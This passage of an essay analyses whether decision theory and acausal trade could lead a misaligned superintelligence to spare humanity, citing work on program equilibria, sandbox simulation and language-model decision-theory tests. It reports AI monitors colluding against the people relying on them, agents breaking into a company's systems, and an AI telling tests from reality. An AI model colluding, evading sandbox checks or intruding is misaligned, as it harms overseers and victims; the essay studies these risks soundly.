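A smaller demand might not work either, according to Soares. He estimates that a star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, so people would need to be only very slightly more likely to release an AI that would give them one. But he thinks a superintelligence could rule out even that slight difference. This would take evidence equivalent to about 80 coin tosses, and the AI could study records and brain scans to see that its makers had looked in the wrong place. People are generally more likely to approve of aligned AIs than misaligned ones, but that doesn't help unless they would have treated this particular AI differently. Nobody can check Soares's estimate of how certain a superintelligence could become, and his case is much more secure for half the universe than for one star system.

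### Cooperating with a rock

Soares compares people who release an AI regardless to a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The comparison comes from the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the choice facing the two copies in sealed rooms. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent following logical decision theory cooperates with a copy of itself, but it defects against the rock and gets 5, because the rock cooperates whatever the agent decides.

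The agent might still cooperate with rocks if other players judged it by whether it did. Suppose 10 per cent of the players it may meet are rocks, and the rest cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a rock. An agent that cooperates with everyone averages 3. An agent that exploits rocks gets 5 when it meets a rock and 1 when it meets anyone else, an average of 1.4. With these payoffs, cooperating with rocks gives the higher average if more than half of the players judge agents this way.

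Soares doubts that being judged by more powerful agents would change the AI's choice, much as he doubts that aliens would hold our deaths against it. An AI that wants paperclips would give other agents weight in proportion to the paperclips they can offer, and these agents would have to offer more than half a universe's worth.

Wei Dai had worried about unreadable players long before this. In his example, many players meet at random in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and each normally cooperates with anyone who has a clean record. Half of the results stay secret. Some smart players can predict which ones, so they defect in those rounds, and everyone knows who these players are. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −10. An ordinary player who cooperates with a smart one therefore expects ½ × 2 + ½ × (−10) = −4,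 while one who defects expects ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5. Ordinary players may stop cooperating with smart ones as a result, which would make being smart a disadvantage.

Yudkowsky replied that truly smart players would foresee this and cooperate even in the secret rounds. Dai answered that ordinary players can't simulate smart ones, so a smart player can gain by starting to cheat in secret without changing what they expect of it. Dai returned to the question after Soares made his argument. If Yudkowsky had been right earlier, it seemed to follow that people could cooperate with an unaligned superintelligence in a single prisoner's dilemma by building it and trusting it to treat them well. Yudkowsky said he had been thinking of players who couldn't predict the secret rounds but could otherwise simulate the smart players faithfully. People can't simulate a superintelligence that way, so on this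 reading he and Dai largely agree about humanity's case.

Dai also has an example in which an agent benefits from being unreadable. As Yudkowsky (2016) describes it in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, 99 agents using logical decision theory and one using causal decision theory play single prisoner's dilemmas without seeing one another's code. Because the 99 can't identify the causal agent, they have to cooperate with everyone to avoid defecting against each other. With the payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0, each of them averages 2.97 and the causal agent gets 5. The 99 still do much better than if they all defected.

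### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz modelled players who can read each other perfectly. In his games, each player submits a program that receives the other's source code and then chooses an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. In Tennenholtz's version, players submit programs that can read each other's code, and mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium. Each player can submit a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both do, each gets 3. If one player submits a different program instead, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

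This cooperation is very brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a program written in C++ and one written in Python defect against each other even if they are equivalent.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a sturdier program called DupocBot. It searches all proofs up to a certain length for one that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. No opponent can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

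Two DupocBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both programs cooperate. If a proof of it exists, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can verify that reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. The programs find this proof and cooperate. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length shows that this works for real programs, provided they search far enough.

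Programs can also run each other instead of looking for proofs. Two programs that each began by simulating the other would never finish, so Caspar Oesterheld designed one that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent. If that probability is 5 per cent, a chain of such simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider this approach more practical than searching for proofs, and it responds identically to opponents that behave identically. But the original design supports only some of the possible equilibria between two players, and doesn't generally work for three or more. The paper's generalisation still can't support every equilibrium that Tennenholtz's programs can unless the players share a source of random numbers.

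Being readable makes a good bargain possible for a weak party but doesn't guarantee one. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) notes that the outcomes program equilibria can support are the individually rational ones, which give each player at least what it could secure on its own. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. If one player can secure everything on its own, it gets everything in the only possible outcome, however well the players can read each other. This formalizes the point that a stronger predictor has a reason to bargain only if it wants something it can't simply take.

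Most agents will be able to read each other only partly. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about which program it faces, rather than that program's code. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency meant that equilibria could support more cooperation, and that more cooperation emerged when more successful programs spread through a population. They consider this dangerous because AIs meant to check one another's work might cooperate against the people relying on them.

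### Paying to simulate the other side

Kovařík and colleagues study a case closer to people dealing with a boxed AI, in which only one side can simulate the other and must pay to do so. Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let an AI from a company called Bobble manage them. If the AI is honest, Alice and Bobble make $25,000 each. If Bobble has told it to cheat, Bobble gets $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Alice doesn't trust Bobble, so she declines and both get nothing.

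Bobble now shares some of the AI's code. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and find out whether it will cheat. She can't do this every time, because if Bobble were certain to be honest, she would be wasting $7,000. But if she never did it, Bobble would cheat.

Let *d* be the chance that Bobble, the AI, cheats. In thousands of dollars, trusting it blindly is worth 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* to Alice. Simulating it, and trusting it only if it proves honest, is worth 25(1 − *d*) − 7. The two are equal when *d* is 0.07. Bobble gets 25 by being honest. By cheating, it gets 150 if Alice trusts it blindly and nothing if she simulates it, so it is indifferent between honesty and cheating when she trusts it blindly one time in six. In this equilibrium, Bobble cheats 7 per cent of the time and Alice simulates it five times in six. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains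 $25,000.

The same calculation with other prices gives:

| Cost of simulating | Chance the AI cheats | How often Alice simulates | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5 times in 6 | $23,750 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5 times in 6 | $16,250 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5 times in 6 | $6,250 |
| over $20,000 | she walks away | never | nothing |

When the AI, Bobble, is easier to simulate, it is more honest, but Alice doesn't check more often. There is still another equilibrium in which Bobble usually cheats and Alice walks away without checking. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in games where lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, making simulation easy enough always adds an equilibrium that is better for both sides.

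In other games, being predicted can hurt both agents. Suppose two partners would each earn 100 from a joint business, but the first could then steal the second's share by guessing the second's four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess leads to prison, so the first partner normally wouldn't try. If the first partner can simulate the second, however, it can learn the password. The second partner expects this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100. Similarly, a weak party might be unable to protect itself by keeping secrets if a stronger one can simulate it completely.

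In the trust game, Alice learns exactly what the AI will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers simulated players that can randomise in a way the simulator can't foresee. If Alice could learn only the odds, Bobble could install an AI that cheats a fifth of the time. Trusting it would then be worth the same to her as walking away, so she would gain nothing to cover the cost of the simulation.

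Simulation is hardest to use where people would need it most. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other side might supply fake code or change the code afterwards, and that the method only works if the AI can't tell a simulation from reality. A promise about half the universe would be even harder to test, because no sandbox on Earth could contain an AI that has conquered the universe. Soares expects a superintelligence to tell simulation from reality easily, for instance because the real world has far more computing power than any simulation people could build.

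### What today's AIs do

Whether any of this affects a real AI depends on the decision theory it follows, and researchers have started to test language models for this. *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports an informal test from early 2026 in which seven leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, all said they would take one box. In a 2020 survey, about 39 per cent of philosophers favoured taking both.

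The models also agreed less when the million was cut to $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. DeepSeek and Grok each calculated that one box is worth about $990 and two are worth about $1,010 with a 99 per cent accurate predictor, but Grok still took one. All the models that answered the smoking question chose to smoke. Choosing to smoke and taking one box together fit logical decision theory better than either of its rivals. The test used only a few prompts, and the models may only have been repeating what people write about these puzzles online.

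DTBench, a test from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is more systematic. Epoch AI describes it as 537 multiple-choice questions about situations like Newcomb's problem. Of these, 407 have correct answers and measure how well a model can reason about such cases. Random guessing would score 40 per cent on them. The other 130 ask which theory the model favours.

Models' choices in games vary more than their answers to Newcomb's problem. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma, with and without telling them how similar the other player was on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Without this information, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. When told the similarity, six models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation somewhere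 between 60 and 80 per cent.

The other models did not follow this pattern. GPT-5.4 mini defected even against a player described as 100 per cent similar, often reasoning that it could not control the other player's choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often, 70 per cent of the time, at 80 per cent similarity, and then less and less until it stopped altogether. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Each setting had only ten samples.

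The models that cooperated seem to have done so mainly out of self-interest. Their written reasoning regularly mentioned their own payoff but rarely the total for both players. As the similarity score rose, more of their reasoning relied on the idea that similar players will choose alike, which appeared in up to 96 per cent of cases. The same idea could make a selfish superintelligence hold back. But the models were easy to mislead. Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, and when models compared their own reasoning with that of others, they tended to judge themselves highly similar. A superintelligence would presumably be harder to fool about whether its choice and a predictor's reward were connected.

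In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote programs that analyse an opponent's code and adapt their strategy to what they find. Duclaux and colleagues also point to reports on the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. Some of those agents ended their own runs to get information for others. The agents may simply have shared a goal, so their apparent cooperation was not necessarily against their own interests.

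Smarter AIs will not necessarily favour cooperation with their predictors, but some test results suggest they might. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic tests in which more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory, a version of logical decision theory, in 100 out of 100 trials.

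But training can have the opposite effect. The same experiment trained the model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1. The training method compared 16 attempts at a time and reinforced those that scored above average against the rest. If half the attempts cooperated, cooperating scored about 0 and defecting about 1, so the training reinforced defection, even though a model that always cooperated would have earned more than one that always defected.

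After training on artificial games, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory when asked directly. On DTBench, 24 of its answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and two moved back. It never agreed before training that cooperating with a copy of oneself is irrational, but it agreed in 18 out of 20 trials afterwards. Companies are unlikely to train their models on games this artificial, and further training might undo the effect. But an AI whose training had taught it to treat copies of itself as strangers would probably also take what it wanted when a more powerful agent was predicting its choice, unless it had some causal reason to hold back.

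## Why might an agent that rules its own universe still trade across possible worlds?

An agent that rules its own universe can take whatever it wants there, so comparative advantage gives it no reason to trade with anyone weaker.

If the agent cares about what happens in many possible worlds, it can take only a small part of what it wants. Others rule most of those worlds, which it can't reach. A paperclip maximiser that wants paperclips there has to give the rulers a reason to make some, just as they have to give it a reason to make what they want in its world. Vladimir Nesov pointed out that comparative advantage then matters again. Each ruler fully controls its own world, and no stronger agent can come and use its atoms for something else.

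The AI's trading partner would be a ruler in another world who cares what happens to the people the AI has overpowered. Those people still have nothing to trade.

### Counterfactual mugging

Trading with a world that never came about means giving something up in return for something you will never see. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), an honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have handed over $100 had the coin landed tails. The coin lands tails. Omega explains all this and asks for the $100, though you won't get the $10,000 whatever you do now.

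Before the toss, paying had an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and refusing had an expected value of zero. If you had known about the game, you could have committed to paying by signing a contract to lose $1,000 if you refused. But you hear about it only after the coin has landed. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands tails in nearly every quantum branch, so you can't assume that another version of you is collecting the money.

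People who would pay often ask you to imagine that the coin had landed heads and Omega said it would have given you $10,000 if you were the sort of person who pays. You would then wish you were, and the only way to be that sort of person is to pay when Omega asks. People who would refuse answer that they already know how the coin landed.

One reader suggested a more ordinary case. A lottery has two tickets left at $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are away, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Many people would feel they owe Bob $100. But they will go on living next to Bob and may want more favours from him, whereas Omega never comes back.

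Another reader invented No-mega, an equally honest predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If you will meet one of the two, and the chance that it is No-mega is *p*, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000*p*. You should therefore be willing to pay only if *p* is below about 33 per cent. Nesov's defenders reply that once you have met Omega, it is much more likely to exist than No-mega is.

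An AI considering whether to spare people faces the same difficulty, because it can imagine worlds that would reward it for killing them. It needs some reason to think that these worlds are rarer or have less to offer than worlds that would reward it for mercy. There probably is one, since many civilisations that control their AIs would want people like themselves to survive elsewhere, and it is harder to see who would want to reward killing them.

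### The AI that might have existed instead

Nesov soon applied the game to AI. The coin flip becomes whether people manage to build an aligned AI. Suppose they fail, and a paperclip maximiser takes over. The aligned AI they might have built plays the part of Omega. For the maximiser, giving humanity a small part of the world corresponds to paying the $100. The reward is that the aligned AI turns part of the world where it exists into paperclips.

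Unlike Omega, the aligned AI has a reason to trade, because it wants people to survive in the worlds where its makers failed, and only the maximiser can arrange that.

A variant of the game makes paying look even better. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who pays is then certain to end up $9,900 richer. The bargain between the AIs offers neither of them a certain gain in its own world, because each gives up resources there and gets its reward in the other. A maximiser that spares people will see fewer paperclips for as long as it exists, so the trade is worthwhile only if it cares about paperclips in a world it knows only by calculation.

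Someone objected that humanity's wishes would be lost among those of every other agent that might have existed. Nesov answered that the maximiser cares about agents that would do something for it, not about possible preferences as such, and gives those agents influence according to how probable they were. An aligned AI had a real chance of existing. It would also share nearly all of its history with the maximiser, so the maximiser could more easily work out what the AI would want and do.

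The objector replied that the maximiser could look further back, to a time when humanity might never have evolved. Nesov thought the maximiser might have too little information about such remote possibilities to identify a partner in them, so most would average out. His answer is plausible, but it depends on how far back an updateless agent goes when deciding what might have happened.

Nesov concluded from this that if people can't have an aligned AI, a misaligned one is much better than extinction with no AI, because it can trade with aligned AIs in other possible worlds. He added that raising the chance of an aligned AI matters far more. He later said he had become significantly less certain of the argument and didn't see how anyone could use it.

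### Dai's global bargain

Wei Dai extended the reasoning beyond two AIs. He began with two agents in the same world that know each other's source code. If each adopts a shared set of preferences because the other will too, they are in effect cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. The same should hold for agents in different possible worlds if each can identify the other. All sufficiently intelligent and reflective agents would arrive at a single set of preferences, a compromise between their original ones, either by repeating this step or by making one deal among everybody.

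Nesov thought the agents could merge without rewriting themselves. Three cooperating agents behave exactly like one merged agent, so the merger is just another way of describing their cooperation. He also thought the bargain had to be better for everyone than any deal a smaller group could make on its own.

An agent's bargaining power in such a deal depends on the weight of its world and the resources it controls there. An agent that rules a probable world has more to offer than one that rules an improbable world of the same size. Dai noted that the agents would still need a rule for turning these facts into a compromise, and would all have to reach the same one without discussing it.

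Dai also wondered how so many potential partners could find one another. Nesov compared this with planning for the future, where a person can't list every possible outcome but can still act on many of them at once. He later agreed that the analogy was bad and no longer thought a global bargain was probably feasible, though he still considered it possible in theory.

### Where the gains come from

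A trade between worlds creates no new resources, so it isn't obvious how both sides could gain. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. An aligned AI rules one for humanity, and a paperclip maximiser rules the other. Humanity's utility in each world is the square root of its share of that world, so the first 1 per cent is worth 0.1 and the whole is worth 1. The maximiser's utility in each world equals its share. Without trade, each has an expected utility of 0.5.

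If humanity gives up 2 per cent of its world for 1 per cent of the maximiser's, humanity's expected utility is ½√0.98 + ½√0.01, or about 0.545. The maximiser's is ½ × 0.02 + ½ × 0.99 = 0.505.

Both sides gain because the last 2 per cent of a world humanity already has is worth only about 0.01 to it, while the first 1 per cent of a world where it has nothing is worth ten times as much. Humanity would gain by giving up anything up to 19 per cent of its world for that 1 per cent, and the maximiser would gain by receiving anything above 1 per cent in return.

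They could trade far more than this. A reader of *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem* suggested that the aligned AI turn 60 per cent of its universe into paperclips and that the maximiser leave 40 per cent of its own to humanity. With the same utilities, humanity would expect 0.63 and the maximiser 0.6. Both sides benefit from any deal that gives humanity the same share of each world, provided the share is between 25 and 50 per cent.

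Humanity probably has a good reason to prefer a certain 40 per cent of the universe to an even chance of all of it, because the first resources go to the most important needs. Another reader thought this preference was a bias that people would do well to remove, but someone who needs a dollar for bread, and would spend a second one on a circus ticket, has a good reason not to gamble the first.

If humanity's goal were also linear, neither side could gain without the other losing. Suppose humanity gives up a share *x* of its world for a share *y* of the maximiser's. Humanity's expected share changes by ½(*y* − *x*) and the maximiser's by ½(*x* − *y*), and these changes add up to zero. Two agents with linear goals can both gain only if they must give up different amounts to produce the same thing, for example because one of them rules a world better suited to making what the other wants.

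The two worlds need not be equally likely. If humanity's world has less weight, the maximiser asks for a larger share of it:

| Weight of humanity's world | Lowest price for 1% of the maximiser's world | Humanity expects without trade | Humanity expects with trade at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% of humanity's world | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 9% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 2% | 49% | 0.02 | 0.11 |
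| 0.5% | more than all of it | 0.005 | can't afford it |

In the last row, humanity could still get 0.25% of the maximiser's world in exchange for about half of its own world. So even a small chance of success can be enough to trade with, as long as people want a little of each world much more than all of one.

### Adding up across worlds

These sums take the square root in each world separately and then add the results. Dai argued that this is the right way to treat possible worlds, since expected utility is by definition a weighted sum over possible outcomes. If humanity instead took the square root of its average holding across both worlds, trading 2 per cent for 1 per cent would leave it worse off, because that average would fall from 50 to 49.5 per cent.

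Dai's argument is less decisive for distant regions that all exist. Someone might want one flourishing civilisation to exist somewhere and care much less about a second. If an aligned AI had that preference and was already looking after such a civilisation, it would have little reason to trade for the survival of another.

Dai thought that getting all of the reachable universe is a hundred times as good as getting 1 per cent of it, because an aligned AI can trade whatever it doesn't need at home for things that people value in other worlds. Nesov took this to mean that much of what such an AI achieves might happen in worlds it doesn't control.

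Some possible worlds might have far more resources than ours, perhaps because their physics allows much more powerful computers. Dai suggested that their rulers might trade a small share of their resources for a large share of our world's, and that we might eventually get most of our value this way.

Suppose a ruler has a million units of resources and we have one, and the ruler values its holdings in each world by their square root. Giving us one unit lowers its utility at home from 1,000 to 999.9995, while getting half of our unit adds 0.71. If the two worlds have equal weight, the ruler gains far more than it loses, and we receive twice what we give up. But a paperclip maximiser could make the same deal in our place, and the ruler might want something other than human survival in return. Rich worlds therefore give the AI more reason to trade but don't by themselves protect people.

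### Cooperation between similar minds

A deal between an aligned AI and a maximiser requires each to work out what a particular agent in another world would do. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) proposed a kind of cooperation that only needs some of the agents elsewhere to make decisions in similar ways. It is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds.

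Oesterheld starts with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people get the same letter, saying that they all think alike about strange problems. Each can cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or defect, which gives the defector $5. Defecting pays $5 more whatever the others do, but each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and only $5 if everyone defects. A player who believes the letter can treat their own choice as strong evidence of what the others will choose, and so should cooperate. Hofstadter called this superrationality.

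Because the other players are similar to it, the player can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that they are cooperating, without needing to simulate them.

Oesterheld argues that in a large enough universe, agents with different goals are playing this game all the time. He imagines an agent that only wants to reduce suffering and lives in a world with hardly any left. It could reduce suffering a little more, which is worth 1 to it, or build a happy and interesting society, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere. Elsewhere, an agent that cares about art and interesting things has nearly run out of ways to add to them, but its world is still full of suffering that it could easily relieve. If the two agents think alike, each has reason to do what the other values.

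Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, distinguishes evidential cooperation from acausal trade, in which agents reach an agreement by simulating each other. Evidential cooperation involves no agreement with a particular partner, and an agent may help another that cannot help it in return. If A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A, each still has reason to help, because its own decision is evidence about the decision of the agent that can help it.

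### A shared goal

Oesterheld works out when helping is worthwhile in a simple case. Suppose all the agents in a group are certain to choose alike. Each can produce *b*ᵤ for its own goal, or *b*ₒ for each of *k* members of the group chosen at random. If they all help, each agent gets *kb*ₒ on average, so helping is better when

*kb*ₒ > *b*ᵤ.

If each agent can help one other agent, it should do so whenever it can do even slightly more for that agent's goal than for its own. A paperclip maximiser that accepted this would give up 100 paperclips to provide something worth 101 to a stranger.

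Real agents face different choices in different places, so they need a common standard. Oesterheld proposes that they all maximise a compromise utility function,

*u*\* = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ,

in which *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the agents' own utility functions and the λs are weights. If each agent's actions add separately to the total, each can maximise its part of the sum at home without knowing exactly what the others are doing.

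Giving each agent's utility function equal weight doesn't ensure a fair compromise, because utility has no natural unit, and multiplying a function by 100 doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Putting every function on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't solve this problem. In Oesterheld's example, a millionaire who compromises with a beggar on those terms spends half her money on the beggar's wishes and gets almost nothing back, so she has no reason to join. Oesterheld therefore wants weights that give everyone the same expected gain, although that gain is also difficult to measure.

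Treutlein proves part of this more formally. If the agents want an outcome where none can do better without another doing worse, they must all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. He prefers to take the weights from bargaining theory, because setting them by rescaling everyone's utilities can leave some agents worse off than if they had never compromised.

An agent that doesn't care what happens in other worlds can't trade with them, since nobody there can do anything for it. To trade, an agent also needs some idea of what agents in other worlds want. People could only make rough guesses, but a superintelligence could presumably do better by studying how evolution and culture tend to shape the goals of intelligent species.

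### Are unlike minds similar enough?

The players in Hofstadter's game know that they think alike, but an AI and a ruler on the far side of the universe may have almost nothing in common, so the choice of one may be very weak evidence of what the other chooses.

Oesterheld replies that in a large universe, even weak correlations between agents' decisions add up. Suppose 99.99 per cent of agents make their decisions in ways unrelated to yours, but a billion others remain, each 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate if you do. If you cooperate, you should then expect 10 million more of them to cooperate than if you don't. He also doubts that many agents tend to do the opposite of what you do. If you learned that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated, you would presumably think cooperation slightly more common, not less.

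A large number of agents isn't by itself a reason to cooperate, because it also multiplies what an agent gains by being selfish. Suppose there are a million agents, 10,000 of which share your goal. Each can take $1 for its own goal or produce $3 and divide it equally among all the agents' goals. Your choice makes agents that share your goal 0.2 per cent more likely to choose the same way, and other agents 0.1 per cent more likely.

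You can expect about $21 for your goal if you take the dollar, nearly all of it from agents that share that goal, and about $30 if you divide the $3, nearly all of it from agents that don't. But taking the dollar would be better if your choice made those other agents less than about 0.07 per cent more likely to make the same choice. That threshold would hardly change if the universe were a thousand times larger with the same proportions. The better choice depends on how strongly your decision is connected with those of agents that have other goals, compared with those of agents that share yours.

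Oesterheld discusses the extreme version of this worry, in which an agent's choices are evidence only about what near-copies of itself will do. Those near-copies would mostly share its goal, so they would have little to trade. He is sceptical, because agents with very different goals can still use the same decision theory. This is plausible for Alice's two AIs, which differ only in their goals, but much more speculative for a paperclip maximiser and an AI built by an unknown species. Nobody has a good way to measure how closely such agents' choices are connected.

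### When each side doubts that the other exists

The gains also depend on how common an agent thinks other goals are. An agent that is sure everyone shares its goal has nobody to trade with. In Treutlein's model, an agent benefits from a compromise only if it expects to gain more from agents with other goals than it loses when agents that share its goal compromise too.

One of his examples has two kinds of agent, each ruling many universes, with utility in each universe again equal to the square root of the resources devoted to their goal. Let *p* be the chance that either kind gives to another universe having a ruler of the other kind. In the best symmetrical deal, each gives the other's goal a share *p*²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²) of its universe:

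| Chance given to the other kind (*p*) | Share given to the other's goal | Gain over no deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.005% |

When *p* is small, halving it cuts the gain to about a quarter. Treutlein, following Stuart Armstrong, calls this a "double decrease". Each side thinks the other is rarer, so it gives less and also puts less weight on what it gets back. The gains shrink more slowly if utility rises with the logarithm of resources.

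The agents here disagree because each thinks its own kind is more common. When humanity and the maximiser agreed that humanity's world had 2 per cent of the weight, trade could still raise humanity's expected payoff more than fivefold. Updateless agents that start from the same odds can easily reach such an agreement.

### Rulers that reason causally

A ruler that follows causal decision theory would not cooperate on any of these grounds. Oesterheld illustrates this with three players who own strawberry and vanilla cakes, have different tastes, and can send each other cake but can't communicate. All three would be better off after a suitable exchange, but a causal player keeps all its cake because sending some away doesn't affect what it receives. In the standard equilibrium of Treutlein's model, each agent likewise pursues its own goal in its own universe.

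Treutlein uses another kind of equilibrium, introduced by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, to describe agents that cooperate. In a dependency equilibrium, each agent's action is best given what that action implies about everyone else's. Any outcome that all the agents prefer to the standard equilibrium qualifies. This shows that cooperation is consistent, but so many outcomes qualify that the result can't be used to predict which one will occur.

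A causal agent could rewrite itself before meeting Newcomb's predictor, but that solution doesn't work here because nothing the agent does can affect decisions in distant regions. Quantum branches that haven't separated yet may be an exception. If a quantum event is about to determine which of two AIs takes power, a commitment built into both beforehand causally affects what happens in both branches. Once the branches have separated, a causal AI has no reason to make such a commitment.

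Rulers elsewhere that follow causal decision theory wouldn't stop the others from benefiting from trade. In Oesterheld's calculation, the value of cooperating depends on how many agents choose as you do, not on how many refuse. But humanity would lose its protection if the AI that takes over here follows causal decision theory. Training can push a model toward that theory, as Kimi's games against its own copies showed.

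### An AI that others could cheaply hire

People could try to build an AI that would want to trade even if it were misaligned, rather than just hope that it would. Bostrom (2014) proposed this in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* as a fallback in case nobody works out how to align an AI in time.

The idea is to give the AI a wish that it can't satisfy itself but that others can satisfy with few resources. It might want every distant superintelligence to make a "cookie", a small object such as a particular one-megabyte file. Alien AIs could then gain influence over it by making the file. If some of them care about species like ours, they might use that influence to have it look after people. It would be well placed to do so because, unlike the aliens, it would know who was alive on Earth and what they needed.

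Bostrom calls such a value porous because it extends over an enormous volume but leaves nearly all of it free for other uses. This makes trade worthwhile, because a file that uses hardly any of an alien's resources is worth a great deal to our AI.

His formula for the AI's utility, when its main goal has a positive value, is roughly

*U* = *U*₁(1 + γ*U*₂).

*U*₁ is the AI's main goal, which might be paperclips if alignment fails. *U*₂ is the fraction of independently created alien AIs that make a cookie, and γ sets how much the AI cares about cookies.

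Suppose the AI can reach 10¹¹ galaxies and γ is 0.1. Bostrom writes that it would give up as many as a billion galaxies to get another 1 per cent of alien AIs to make a cookie. His formula gives 100 million, because raising *U*₂ by 0.01 raises *U* by 0.1 per cent. He then supposes that aliens capture 1 per cent of this surplus, that 1 per cent of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have 1 per cent of the influence among those aliens. With the corrected figure, humanity would get 100 galaxies instead of the thousand in his paper, which would still be an extraordinary amount.

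People must be able to program the recipe for the cookie, and a superintelligence must be able to guess it without having seen it. But a civilisation at our level shouldn't be able to find it, or the AI would end up wanting to trade with partners that have little to offer. Nobody should make cookies by accident, either. Bostrom thinks a rough guess would be enough, because a superintelligence could make a septillion different files using few resources.

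A badly chosen definition of *U*₂ could also leave the AI with little reason to trade. If *U*₂ were the fraction of all observable-universe-sized regions that contain a cookie, and only one region in 10²⁰⁰ had a superintelligence, all the aliens together could hardly change that fraction, so the AI would prefer paperclips to anything they offered.

Bostrom's further reason for building in the wish to trade is that an ordinary paperclip maximiser might lack it. It might value only paperclips it made itself, or consider the idea of other worlds too far-fetched to act on. This is also a serious problem for Nesov's argument, since a maximiser that cares only about its own paperclips has no use for paperclips made by an aligned AI.

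The proposal still requires people to give an AI one precise wish that lasts as the AI becomes superintelligent. People who could do that reliably might be able to give it a better goal. They would also be handing influence to strangers, most of whom may be indifferent to us and some of whom may want things we would hate.

### The cosmic host

Ten years later, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) considered what might happen if many powerful agents already coordinate across worlds. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever beings have preferences that dominate at the largest scale, which could be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation, or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists because it could exist in several independent ways. For example, the universe may be very large, or we may live in a simulation.

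The host can influence agents in regions it can't directly control. If a new AI cares about paperclips everywhere, the host can base the number it makes in its own territory on how it expects the AI to behave. Members of the host can also care about the AI for reasons unrelated to the AI itself. One member might want the AI to spare people only because a second member is modelling the AI and will treat the first member differently depending on the result.

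The host might settle on norms through this kind of modelling, or because advanced civilisations come to want similar things. Bostrom argues that we would have moral and self-interested reasons to respect these norms, and to build any superintelligence as a "good cosmic citizen" that respects them too. Such a citizen might be free to use some of its resources for its own projects, as people keep some of their income after tax.

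He notes that some of the self-interested reasons may depend on not knowing one's place in the cosmos, so a better-informed civilisation might lose them. The rule in Alexander's story has the same problem, because it protects the weak only while the strong are unsure of their rank. Agents in separate worlds avoid this problem because a ruler can't reach the worlds it doesn't control, however much it learns. If it cares about what happens there, it always has something to gain from trading with their rulers.

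The essay *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea relies on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligences would want, whether aliens would be rational and expansionist, and whether very different minds would come to think alike. Dai's bargain and Oesterheld's cooperation also need something like the last assumption, although Oesterheld's cooperation needs it to hold for only a small fraction of minds.

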